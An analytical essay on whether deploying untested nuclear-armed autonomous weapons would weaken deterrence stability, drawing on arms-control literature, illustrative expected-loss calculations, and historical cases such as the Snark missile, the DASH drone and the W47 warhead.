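# Untested nuclear-armed autonomous weapons and the stability of deterrence

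## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. It depends on a rival believing that the weapons would survive a first strike, would work, and would not be used until someone in authority ordered it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in its 2026 yearbook that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft. Until now, crews in bombers and submarines and officers in launch bunkers have operated these weapons. Some governments and analysts have begun to consider weapons that would operate with less human involvement, such as uncrewed drones that patrol with a nuclear bomb, torpedoes that navigate across an ocean on their own, and missiles that pick a target after launch. One claim in the literature on nuclear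 risk is that fielding such weapons before anyone has tested and verified them would make deterrence less stable.

### The claim and where it comes from

Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller make the claim most fully in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and became the US under secretary for nuclear security in 2021. Miller was a doctoral student in security studies. They observe that developers are building autonomous systems "in parallel with or before" setting up protocols to test, evaluate, validate and verify them, and before working out how they should fail safely. They add that the technology was immature in 2021, when algorithms had trouble identifying objects reliably,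 reacting in real time, planning a route without GPS and resisting cyberattack. They therefore call fully autonomous nuclear weapons "highly risky" and suggest a ban until the technology is better understood.

Hruby and Miller base the milder phrase, "significant risk", on the lack of test protocols, and the stronger one on immature technology. They give instability as a further reason for the ban, alongside technical risk. The claim that "untested weapons destabilise deterrence" therefore combines two concerns that they mostly treat separately, and the link between them needs its own argument.

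It is also a judgment by informed people, not a finding. Hruby and Miller say they hypothesised most of the applications they discuss from their knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had already argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, partly because an adversary can fool a neural network with doctored inputs. According to SIPRI (2026), Chinese experts have raised related concerns, including that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

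Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a conventional warhead that reportedly finds, selects and strikes targets without an operator. If the reports are right, weapons of this kind are now in combat use, which weakens the 2021 case's premise that the technology is not ready. It does much less to weaken the premise about testing, since armies at war often field weapons before testing them properly.

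### Which weapons are meant

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human control. A semi-autonomous weapon steers itself to a target that people chose. The US Department of Defense also distinguishes the two by who chooses the target. However, Just Security warns that the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning outside the Pentagon, and that the White House has ordered an update of the directive that contains the department's definitions.

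Hruby and Miller define full autonomy as more than choosing a target. They say it would include the ability to change trajectory, avoid obstacles and interceptors, identify a target, loiter and return home, all without human involvement. A torpedo might dodge obstacles and pursuers for days on its way to a harbour that officers picked before launch. It would have several of these abilities but still be semi-autonomous, because people chose the harbour. Target choice is a clearer test than the full list, because the ability to navigate comes in degrees.

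Even so, the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is sometimes unclear. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security raises the case of a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives. A nuclear torpedo sent against "the carrier group in this stretch of sea" would pose the same problem with far more at stake. The distinction also depends on what a weapon is permitted to do, as well as what it can do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators must approve each strike. The same machine could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on an order or a setting, and a rival may not know which.

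Hruby and Miller's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes ballistic missiles, even though a missile flies for half an hour without outside communication. People select its target and program its course before launch, and the automation on board only keeps it on that course. The definition also excludes crewed bombers and submarines, because people operate them and release weapons with preselected targets.

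Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine or vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon and releases it. A delivery vehicle is the missile, torpedo or bomb that takes the warhead to its target and is not meant to return. A government has normally decided to attack when it launches a missile, but it can send out a platform before deciding, because the platform can patrol for days and return. If nobody is on board, the decision to start a nuclear war then depends on a radio link to distant operators, the onboard software, or both. A missile that can circle for a long time while awaiting the order to strike has features of both categories, and a rival who detects its launch cannot tell whether an attack has begun.

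Hruby and Miller judged in 2021 that no fully autonomous nuclear weapon, by their definition, existed. President Putin had announced two autonomous nuclear delivery vehicles in 2018, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile. Hruby and Miller thought the Poseidon was "probably semi-autonomous" and found no public detail on the Burevestnik's autonomy. The American B-21 bomber is to have an option to fly without a crew, but only for non-nuclear missions.

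It is harder to say whether the 2021 judgment still holds. SIPRI reports that most nuclear-armed states deployed new nuclear-armed or nuclear-capable systems during 2025, but a count of new systems does not show how autonomous any of them is. The autonomous weapons that Just Security lists are all conventional. The judgment is best read as describing the situation in 2021, because later evidence neither overturns it nor amounts to a proper re-examination.

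Official promises of human control do not clearly rule out autonomous nuclear weapons. SIPRI records that China and the United States affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have not defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight. On a narrow reading, a president could keep the promise while personally authorising the launch of a weapon that then selects its own target. Hruby and Miller seem to recognise this, since the declarations they propose for nuclear-armed states include one that humans will always authorise nuclear use and a separate one that the state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

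Warning and command systems are a related but separate subject. Automated retaliatory launch means a system that can order or carry out nuclear retaliation with little or no human decision at the time. Such a system is not a weapon that travels to a target, so evidence about it is relevant to the claim only by analogy. The same is true of early-warning computers, where the usual concern is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over their own judgment. In flight-simulator experiments cited by Horowitz and colleagues, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to miss problems that the aid had not flagged.

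### Two meanings of verification

"Verification" has two unrelated meanings in this field, and Hruby and Miller use both on a single page. Their discussion of verification protocols for autonomous systems is about technical verification, the owner's check that a system meets its specification. They also call a complete ban "more verifiable" than a partial one, by which they mean treaty verification, one state's check that another keeps to an agreed limit.

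Validation complements technical verification by checking that the specification fits the real task. Suppose a navy specifies that a torpedo must recognise a certain ship from its engine noise, and the torpedo does so in every trial. The navy has verified the torpedo, but if the enemy's ships sail among decoys that make the same noise, the specification was wrong, and validation should have revealed the error.

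A weapon can pass its owner's technical verification even if a rival cannot verify that it complies with a treaty. Its software may work as designed, but foreign inspectors, who can measure a hull or count missiles, have no way to see whether the code allows it to choose targets. Horowitz and colleagues make a related point about automated command systems, arguing that because the automation is in software, a state may struggle to show a rival what it does before a crisis. Conversely, inspectors may count a missile correctly and find it within every agreed limit while its guidance has a fault that would appear only in use. The claim about untested weapons concerns technical verification, and treaty verification becomes relevant when states try to address the problem.

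### What "tested" can mean without explosions

The United States ended explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and since 1998 only North Korea has announced a nuclear explosion. Engineers in other countries now test the parts of a nuclear weapon separately, and no country launches the complete weapon with a live warhead and lets it explode. Engineers fly the real missile with an instrumented dummy in place of the warhead. They set off the warhead's conventional explosive around substitute metals, or around plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They also take apart warheads from the stockpile to look for ageing, compare computer models with records of past explosions, and run the guidance software on recorded and simulated inputs.

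In this claim, "untested" must refer to the parts of the weapon that can be tested, above all its autonomy, which covers whether it navigates correctly, tells its target from other objects, and stops when it should. If the word meant "never exploded as a whole", it would apply to every nuclear missile that entered service after the halt to nuclear test explosions. A dummy warhead works as well as a live one for testing the autonomous functions, so the halt does not justify leaving them untested. It does prevent anyone from observing how a fault in the navigation software would affect a working warhead.

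The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides a usable standard for the rest. It requires verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic trials that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further instructions. If developers substantially change an autonomous weapon's algorithms, mission or targets beyond what senior officials approved, the weapon generally needs a new senior review. The directive is written for weapons in general, and Hruby and Miller report that the United States has no plan to make its nuclear weapons autonomous, so it should not be read as a description of nuclear practice.

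"Untested" covers different conditions. A weapon may never have flown, it may have flown several times on a home range along a known route with nobody trying to stop it, or it may have passed realistic trials and then received new software. Data are a common obstacle, because an algorithm can fail abruptly in a situation for which it has no rule or training, which engineers call brittleness. Hruby and Miller expect that real data for nuclear uses will be scarce and that developers will have to simulate some of it, so the tests will be only as reliable as the simulation.

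Unlike most machines, nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate order arrives and must never go off or launch without one. Horowitz and colleagues take this "always-never dilemma" from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers it impossible to satisfy both requirements fully. Nuclear surety means the measures that keep the weapons safe, secure and under positive control. A successful flight is evidence that a weapon will work when ordered, but it gives engineers rather little evidence that the weapon won't go off or launch without an order.

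Software adds the risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables every weapon of a type at once. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, because all ran the same faulty code.

### Stability and unintended escalation

"Stability" also has more than one sense, and a weapon may improve stability in one sense while reducing it in another. All the senses are based on second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine that the attacker cannot find gives its owner this ability even if every silo at home is destroyed. When both sides have it, neither can disarm the other by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling set this condition for a stable balance in 1960.

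Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Two states that keep all their bombers on a few exposed runways lack it, because whichever attacks first destroys the other's force on the ground. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build more or newer weapons to keep its deterrent. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is an example of this pressure, since Putin presented it as a response to American missile defences. A weapon of this kind might reassure its owner in a crisis, by securing retaliation, and still push the rival to build new defences against it.

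States can also move closer to war without choosing to. Accidental escalation follows from an unintended act, for example when an uninhabited bomber loses its radio link, strays over a border and crashes there with its weapon. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that a state did not realize its rival would treat as escalation. For example, a government might send nuclear-armed drones to circle near a rival's coast as a warning, only for the rival to mistake them for the first wave of an attack. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two states against each other, for instance by hacking one state's drone and using it to strike the other. Horowitz and colleagues consider this last case less likely than a simple loss of control.

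They know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. That record comes from forces with people in the cockpit or at the launch console, so it is weak evidence about weapons that operate without them.

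## How an unproven weapon could weaken or strengthen deterrence

A faulty weapon makes deterrence less stable only if the fault, or the fear of it, changes what happens in a crisis. The weapon could malfunction, or someone could hijack it. Its owner could doubt that it works and so act early or build more weapons, or could trust it too much and take risks. A rival could find its behaviour impossible to predict and assume the worst. Tests would considerably reduce the risk of malfunction but do little to reassure a rival who cannot see the results. An uncrewed weapon that is hard to find and destroy might also strengthen deterrence, even if its owner has not fully tested it.

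These possibilities have to be judged mostly by reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) writes that nobody yet has the evidence to judge empirically how AI will affect nuclear stability, and that there are logical arguments on both sides. Horowitz, a political scientist, co-wrote the 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green and worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. A few survey experiments have asked people how they react to threats of automated retaliation, but such a threat differs from a weapon that travels to its target.

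### Malfunction and hijacking

The crew of a bomber has physical control of the bomb and can switch off a system that malfunctions. The owner of an uninhabited bomber has to rely on encrypted radio links and fail-safe software, such as an instruction to fly home if the link drops. Horowitz and colleagues warn that these measures cannot always guarantee control. They cite the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in the Iranian government's hands. They do not give the cause of the crash. Whether it was a fault or outside interference, the United States would have lost a nuclear bomb to a hostile state if the drone had been carrying one.

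However, the RQ-170 carried no nuclear weapon, and its loss did not start a war. The incident shows that a technically advanced military can lose control of an uninhabited aircraft over hostile territory, but not how often this would happen to a nuclear-armed one, into which the owner would presumably put far more effort.

Hijacking is a related danger. Cutting the radio link closes one route for hackers, but then nobody can recall the weapon, and malicious code can still reach it through the software that ground crews use for maintenance. Hruby and Miller add that false GPS coordinates can divert a drone and that jamming equipment is cheap. If the weapon also selects its own target, an attack that leaders ordered deliberately could accidentally hit the wrong object, perhaps in a third country.

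Engineers can stage many of these situations on a test range by cutting the link, jamming the GPS signal or feeding the weapon false coordinates, and see whether it turns back. They are much less likely to find a rare fault, or one that appears only in a situation nobody thought of. Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow applications. NASA achieved it for the space shuttle through a labour-intensive process. But the shuttle's software had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

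Accidents can also happen when components that each work properly affect one another in unexpected ways. Automation makes this more dangerous by increasing tight coupling, in which one action directly causes the next and leaves people little time to intervene. Engineers have to test the whole system because testing components separately will not reveal these interactions.

Tests offer weaker protection against a deliberate attacker, who can study the defence before choosing a method. One method is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants misleading examples in a machine-learning system's training data. Hruby and Miller note that this is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. They therefore want developers to test algorithms rigorously against it before deployment and to keep checking them afterwards.

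### When fear of a malfunction invites attack: an illustrative calculation

A possible malfunction can weaken deterrence even if it never occurs, because a rival may attack in order to prevent it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that State A has fielded an untested nuclear weapon and that State B is deciding, in a severe crisis, whether to strike first. Let q be the chance, in B's estimate, that A will attack if B waits. Let D1 be B's loss if it strikes first, which comes mainly from A's retaliation, and D2 its loss if A strikes first. By waiting, B can expect to lose q × D2. It therefore does better to strike first if

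q > D1/D2.

With D1 = 60 and D2 = 100, the threshold is 0.6. If q is 0.55, B expects to lose 55 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it doesn't attack.

Now suppose B also believes that A's new weapon has a 0.15 chance of launching during the crisis without an order. If the two dangers are independent, B escapes both with a probability of 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38. The chance that B suffers an attack therefore rises to about 0.62, above the threshold. B now does better to strike first, even though A is no more hostile than before.

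The same weapon may also add to A's ability to retaliate. If it raises D1 from 60 to 75, the threshold rises to 0.75 and deterrence holds. With these numbers, any D1 above 61.75 would be enough. Better testing could also make deterrence hold without raising D1, if it convinced B that the chance of an unordered launch was below about 0.11.

The calculation assumes that a first strike by B would prevent the unordered launch. That is plausible for a weapon in a known hangar but much less so for one hidden at sea. If the unordered launch would occur anyway and bring B's loss to 100 whatever B did, B's expected loss would be 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 100, or 66, from striking first and about 62 from waiting, so B would wait. B may fear a weapon it cannot find, but the weapon's faults give B no reason to attack, because an attack would not remove them. By this reasoning, the most dangerous weapon is one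 that might launch without an order and is easy to destroy.

Two further assumptions in the calculation exaggerate the danger. One is that an unordered launch by one weapon would do as much damage as a full attack. The other is that B is in a crisis and already thinks war is more likely than not. If q were 0.01, as it might be in a calmer period, the same faulty weapon would raise B's estimate only to about 0.16, far below the threshold.

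### An owner who doubts the weapon

A government that is unsure whether its weapon would work in retaliation may want to use its other forces before a first strike destroys them. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a state might put its forces on higher alert or allow commanders in the field to launch if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's technology threatened its deterrent. Doubt about the state's own weapon could plausibly lead to the same steps, which leave less time to correct a mistake. The state might also buy more weapons as insurance, and its rival might then build more too.

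If the doubt concerns shared software, adding more weapons does little to reduce it. Suppose, as another illustration, that a state has six weapons of one type, each 90% reliable, with unrelated causes of failure. The chance that all six fail is one in a million, so the state is almost sure to deliver at least one. Now add a 20% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a navigation error, that makes every weapon of that type fail. The chance of delivering at least one falls to about 80%, and would be about the same with sixty weapons.

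The state would be better off with six weapons that each worked only half the time but failed for unrelated reasons, because at least one would get through about 98% of the time. It could also divide the six good weapons between two designs with separate software. If each design had an independent 20% chance of a fault that affected all its weapons, the chance of delivering at least one weapon would be about 96%.

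Tests are particularly useful for finding a fault that all the weapons share, because engineers who find it in one weapon can correct it in the rest. But the tests have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. The F-22s that lost their navigation in 2007 had the same fault on every earlier flight, and it appeared only when they crossed the International Date Line. The number of successful trials that would justify lowering the 20% figure is a separate, statistical question.

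An attacker would look at the 80% differently, because it worries that the weapon will work. In discussing strikes on mobile missiles and submarines, Horowitz and colleagues argue that even a low probability of a single weapon surviving could deter an attack, since one weapon can destroy a city. A poorly tested weapon might therefore deter a rival quite well and still leave its owner nervous that it will fail. This limits what anyone can conclude from the possibility of failure alone, and most of the danger comes from how the owner acts on its doubts.

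The effect on deterrence depends largely on what other forces the owner has. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the risks of AI in nuclear command and control can be understood only in the context of a country's whole nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. The same applies to a weapon. A state could tolerate a torpedo of doubtful quality if it also had missile submarines and hundreds of silos, but not if it relied on the torpedo for retaliation.

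Owners can also trust a weapon too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing either make a mistake. Horowitz calls this mismatch a "trust gap". His historical example is the Union generals in the American Civil War who kept to muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. If leaders react the same way, one conspicuous test failure might make them lose faith in a fairly reliable weapon.

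### An owner who trusts it too much

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot units, which had a culture of trusting the system without question. The parallel with a nuclear weapon is loose, because the crews relied on a machine to identify aircraft, while the owner of a nuclear-armed drone would rely on a prediction of how the drone itself would behave. Still, the error is similar, since people who were supposed to check the machine stopped doing so.

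Leaders who made this error with a nuclear weapon might send it closer to a rival's border than they would send a crewed bomber, or press harder in a crisis because they were sure they could call it back. Horowitz suggests that such misplaced trust changes with experience. At first, people think a new technology is more effective than it is, and he expects the risk to stability to be greatest then. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With more experience, their expectations come to match its performance. He and Lauren Kahn have found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI are the most prone to overconfidence, so teaching people a system's limits may help before they have much experience with it.

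This is a conceptual model, and Horowitz notes several exceptions. MP3 and DVD players, for example, improved steadily without a period of inflated expectations. Accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He thinks a little excess doubt may be useful for software that detects missile attacks, because it makes operators less likely to accept a false alarm.

His model is harder to apply to nuclear weapons because the relevant experience is scarce. Crews can learn from years of patrols how well a drone navigates and obeys recall orders in peacetime, but not how it performs in a nuclear war, with its satellites gone and its bases destroyed. Horowitz and colleagues similarly warn that if software that advises leaders in a crisis has a good peacetime record, leaders could become too confident in it under conditions in which nobody has seen it work.

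Tests can therefore encourage too much trust as well as correct it. After ten successful flights along a familiar route, a president might conclude that the weapon works in general, where an engineer might conclude only that it can fly that route. Leaders would learn more about the weapon's limits from trials that push it until it fails than from another success, provided that someone reports the failures to them.

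Even justified confidence in a weapon can encourage its owner to take risks. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a "stability-instability paradox", in which states that feel safe from nuclear attack become more willing to take risks at lower levels of conflict. Horowitz and colleagues mention it in connection with Russia's nuclear torpedo, which might make Russian leaders bolder by reassuring them that they could retaliate. Testing would not solve this problem, and could make it slightly worse by giving the owner better grounds for confidence.

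### A rival who cannot predict it

Hruby and Miller accept that an autonomous weapon could make retaliation more secure, because it could fly close to the ground or travel deep undersea to avoid detection. But they argue that its unpredictability tends to offset this gain. Because such a weapon can manoeuvre, fly long distances and loiter, a rival has no clear picture of what an attack would look like, and may assume the worst and escalate.

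Missile submarines are also hard to find, but as Lin notes, analysts usually regard them as stabilising. A plausible reason the same objection does not apply to them is that a submarine's conduct is fairly predictable, even though its location is uncertain. It has a crew under military discipline, and rivals have watched such crews wait for orders for decades. Rivals have no comparable record for a weapon whose software might change its course or, if it is fully autonomous, its target. If this explanation is right, the objection is stronger against weapons that come close to a rival's territory than against those that patrol in a remote part of the ocean.

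Testing would improve the weapon's behaviour, but a rival would gain little from results that the owner kept secret. Publishing them might not resolve the rival's doubts either. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and that people generally cannot work out from them what rules the system follows. The owner may therefore know how the weapon behaved in trials but not why, and so be unable to explain its behaviour to the rival. A weapon that runs on rules written by programmers is easier to analyse, but the owner would still have to show the rival those rules.

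Uncertainty about a rival's software can also cause a state to field an unproven weapon. The executive summary of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, ed., 2019) describes a scenario in which a state adopts new and untested technology, or changes its nuclear doctrine, only because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation. The belief might be false, and the new weapon might then alarm the rival for similar reasons.

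In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue that opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other faster than people can intervene, and so escalate a clash that neither government wanted. Neither state could test this interaction alone, and they could not test it together without exposing their software to each other. Altmann and Sauer are concerned mainly with conventional weapons operating close to one another. Two nuclear torpedoes would be unlikely to meet, but one might well encounter autonomous craft that the rival had sent to hunt it.

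### Survivability, and the states that would want it most

The main argument for uninhabited nuclear weapons is that they might survive a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues note that crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have flown for 80. With refuelling, such an aircraft might stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke, so an attacker could not count on catching it on the ground. Its owner could also keep it in the air for longer as a signal during a crisis. Horowitz thinks the gain in security could be greatest for countries with few nuclear weapons and platforms. Hruby and Miller add that a weapon that could locate its target precisely might let a state manage with fewer and less powerful warheads.

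These benefits depend on performance that only tests can establish. A drone with enough fuel for a week gives little security if its software fails on the second day or air defences can easily shoot it down. Horowitz and colleagues caution that cheap drones, which would appeal to poorer nuclear states, are unlikely to survive as well as expensive ones. A rival may still be unwilling to act on the assumption that the weapon will fail, in which case the weapon deters before anyone has proved that it works. This is the best argument against the claim that untested weapons are always destabilising, but it applies mainly to weapons that would probably fail by doing nothing and is much weaker for those that might launch without an order.

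Scholars also disagree about whether governments would field such weapons without proper tests. Horowitz is fairly optimistic, arguing that militaries want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control, above all over nuclear weapons. He says the fear in the American military that AI systems will be hard to validate is itself a major obstacle to their adoption. He expects most countries to reject uninhabited nuclear weapons if they think they would lose control of them, though he concedes that Russia is a large exception.

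Competition could weaken this caution. Hruby and Miller quote Horowitz's co-author Paul Scharre, who warns that rushing to field AI before it is fully tested could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. Some contributors to Boulanin's edited volume also fear that nuclear-armed states will lower their safety and reliability standards to keep a technological edge.

Horowitz replies that such a race requires states to feel pressure to deploy AI before it is ready. He argues that accidents become less likely if the technology matures quickly, and that militaries will probably see that it isn't ready if it matures slowly. He thinks the danger is greatest between these cases, when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy AI that still has serious faults. His reply narrows the conditions for a race but doesn't show that they are rare.

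A state may deploy a weapon early out of fear as well as enthusiasm. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state will accept riskier forms of autonomy the more it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz repeats the argument in 2026 and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than states with secure forces. He adds that autocratic leaders may distrust their own officers and prefer to involve fewer people in a launch. He treats these predictions as a question for future evidence.

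The states most likely to field an unproven weapon may also be those that would rely on it most. Such a state has the most to gain if the weapon convinces a rival that retaliation is certain. It also has the fewest other weapons to fall back on if the software fails, so it has the strongest reason to act early when it begins to doubt the weapon. Its leaders may know that the weapon needs more testing and still field it, because they are more afraid of being unable to retaliate during that testing than of relying on an unproven weapon.

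## American nuclear weapons fielded before they were proven in the 1960s

The United States put several unproven nuclear weapons into service around 1960, but it depended on them much less than a small nuclear power would have, because it already had a large bomber force and its first intercontinental ballistic missiles were arriving. Snark was an intercontinental cruise missile that steered by the stars. DASH was an uncrewed helicopter that could carry a nuclear bomb for use against submarines. The W47, a missile warhead with no autonomous functions, had a fault that left many unable to explode after the Navy had sent them to sea. People chose the targets for all three, so none was an autonomous weapon. They are evidence about the other part of the claim, which is about relying on a nuclear weapon before anyone has shown that it works.

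### Snark

In August 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for a missile that could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 miles. According to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, a history published by the Air Force's Air University, the aircraft designer Jack Northrop promised to develop one in two and a half years at an average cost of $80,000 a missile. He expected guidance to take 60% of the effort, and it remained one of the missile's two main problems to the end, along with reliability.

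Snark carried an inertial navigation system, which measured acceleration and used it to calculate how far the missile had travelled and in what direction. Small errors added up over a flight of about eleven hours, so a second device tracked the stars, even in daylight, and corrected the position. The whole system weighed almost a ton. Between 1953 and 1958, engineers tested it on 196 flights aboard B-45 bombers, for a total of about 450 hours. It worked, but the tests averaged only a little over two hours a flight, about a fifth of the time it would have needed to work in a real attack.

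The Air Force measured accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles would land. In 1950 it demanded a radius of 1,500 feet. By mid-1954 it had relaxed this to 8,000 feet, or about 1.3 nautical miles, partly because the coming hydrogen bombs would be much more powerful. On test flights of up to 2,100 miles, Snark's radius was about 20 miles. In seven attempts at the full range between June 1958 and May 1959, only one missile reached the target area, and it missed by just over four nautical miles.

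Ballistic missiles were already doing better, though over shorter distances. A paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1959) lists their recent test flights, and most of the missiles fired in August and September landed within about five nautical miles of the target. One fell 237 miles short, apparently because of a propulsion fault.

Many Snarks failed too early in flight for their guidance to matter. The first five launches of the enlarged version, beginning in August 1953, all failed, and engineers did not recover one until the 31st flight, in October 1956. Many crashed off Cape Canaveral. Northrop had planned for the missile to dive into its target, but tests showed that its control surfaces were inadequate, so the company redesigned it so that the nose broke away and fell on its own. Air Force crews began launching Snarks in October 1957. Two of their first seven reached the area where the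 nose was supposed to separate, and one of those landed within four miles of the aiming point. Of the last ten missiles launched in the programme, one flew the planned distance.

Snark's first full-range test flight, to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, also revealed that existing maps showed the island in the wrong place. Even a missile that met its specification could have flown to the mapped coordinates and missed. Snark was so inaccurate that the map error made little practical difference, but validation should catch errors of this kind.

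In December 1956 a Snark missile on a test flight stopped responding to control and disappeared towards the Brazilian jungle. A farmer found it in 1982. Because Brazil was a friendly country and the flight was a test, the loss led to newspaper jokes rather than a crisis. The incident shows that an uncrewed missile could fly out of control towards a country uninvolved in the test. Unlike a drone that patrols in peacetime, Snark would have posed this danger mainly after a war had begun.

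Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force and would have used Snark, questioned the missile's reliability and vulnerability from 1951. In 1954 it warned against relying on "a capability which does not in fact exist". In November 1959 it recommended cancelling Snark, but Air Force headquarters refused. The first Snark went on alert at Presque Isle in Maine on 18 March 1960, according to Anderson's *The Day They Lost the Snark*. By February 1961 the base had 30 missiles, each with a warhead of about four megatons, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

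President Kennedy ordered the Snark missiles withdrawn the next month, calling them "obsolete and of marginal utility", according to Brookings. He cited Snark's low reliability, its inability to get through air defences, its unprotected launch sites and the lack of positive control. Unlike a bomber crew, a Snark could not be ordered to turn back or attack a different target. The Air Force disbanded the unit in June 1961. By then it had a better weapon, the Atlas ballistic missile, which had gone on alert five months before the first Snark.

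This history bears on the disagreement about whether armed forces would field weapons that do not work. Strategic Air Command tested the weapon, distrusted it and tried to stop it, as Horowitz expects militaries to do, but headquarters put the weapon on alert anyway. Some of the command's resistance may have come from loyalty to crewed bombers, since *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* also describes a prejudice against uncrewed weapons among airmen. But the test results supported the command's doubts.

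### DASH

The Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter (DASH) was a reusable launch platform. Smithsonian Magazine says the Navy had brought old destroyers back into service to hunt Soviet submarines, but their decks were too small for a full-size helicopter. In April 1958 the Navy hired Gyrodyne to adapt its one-man Rotorcycle with as few changes as possible. The history site Gyrodyne Helicopters says the aim was to see whether an uncrewed version could deliver conventional and nuclear weapons and take off from a destroyer in swells of up to 20 feet.

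Accounts differ on which nuclear weapon the DASH drone was meant to carry. Smithsonian Magazine names the Mk 57 depth bomb, while Gyrodyne Helicopters' *DASH Weapon System* says the drone was originally built for the Mk 17, which had a W44 warhead. DASH could also carry conventional homing torpedoes, so its design does not show that any ship ever launched the drone with a nuclear bomb.

According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2026), the uncrewed helicopter DASH was neither the most sophisticated helicopter nor the safest, but people considered this acceptable. Designers have one less reason to prevent crashes when an aircraft has no crew. Carrying a nuclear bomb gives them a new reason, but they may not give it as much weight as a crew's safety.

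The bombs also needed safety work. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) lists both the W44 and the Mk 57, which it calls the B57, among weapons that required nuclear tests after deployment. Miller, Brown and Alonso were officials of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. For both weapons, the tests concerned performance with age and "one-point safety". A weapon is one-point safe if its conventional explosive can go off accidentally at a single point without causing a significant nuclear explosion. A bomb would need this protection if the helicopter carrying it crashed. If a ship had flown DASH with either bomb before this safety work was done, the aircraft would have been only modestly safe and the bomb's own safety would still have been in question.

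Even so, losing a DASH at sea would have had little effect on nuclear deterrence. The United States didn't rely on depth bombs to retaliate against Soviet cities, and a drone that lost contact near its own ship would probably have sunk with its bomb. Where the bomb fell would matter much more if a drone flew thousands of miles.

### The W47

The W47 mattered far more because it was the warhead of Polaris, the first American ballistic missile carried by submarines. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles. The warhead had the explosive power of about 600,000 tons of TNT and weighed about 600 pounds, which was less than half the weight of most others at the time, according to Naval Gazing.

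Livermore had not managed to make the W47 inherently one-point safe by 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests that lasted until 1961. Without tests, the W47's designers could not develop a safer primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb, so they fitted a mechanical safing device. The device had to complete an arming movement before the warhead could explode properly. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and Miller and colleagues report that the designers had every confidence in this one.

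Corrosion then interfered with the mechanism. Technicians sampled the warheads and found that in many of them the mechanism would not complete the arming movement. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing with age, but they give no percentage. Livermore could find no practical way to repair the mechanism, so it replaced the primary with one already known to be one-point safe and certified the new design with a nuclear test.

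This was a common-cause failure like the one in the earlier six-weapon illustration, although it disabled only some of the warheads. The designers had added the device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and it failed in the safer direction, since corrosion made the warhead less likely to explode at all. In terms of the always-never dilemma, they had protected "never" at the expense of "always". A rival had no reason to fear that a W47 with a corroded device would explode without an order.

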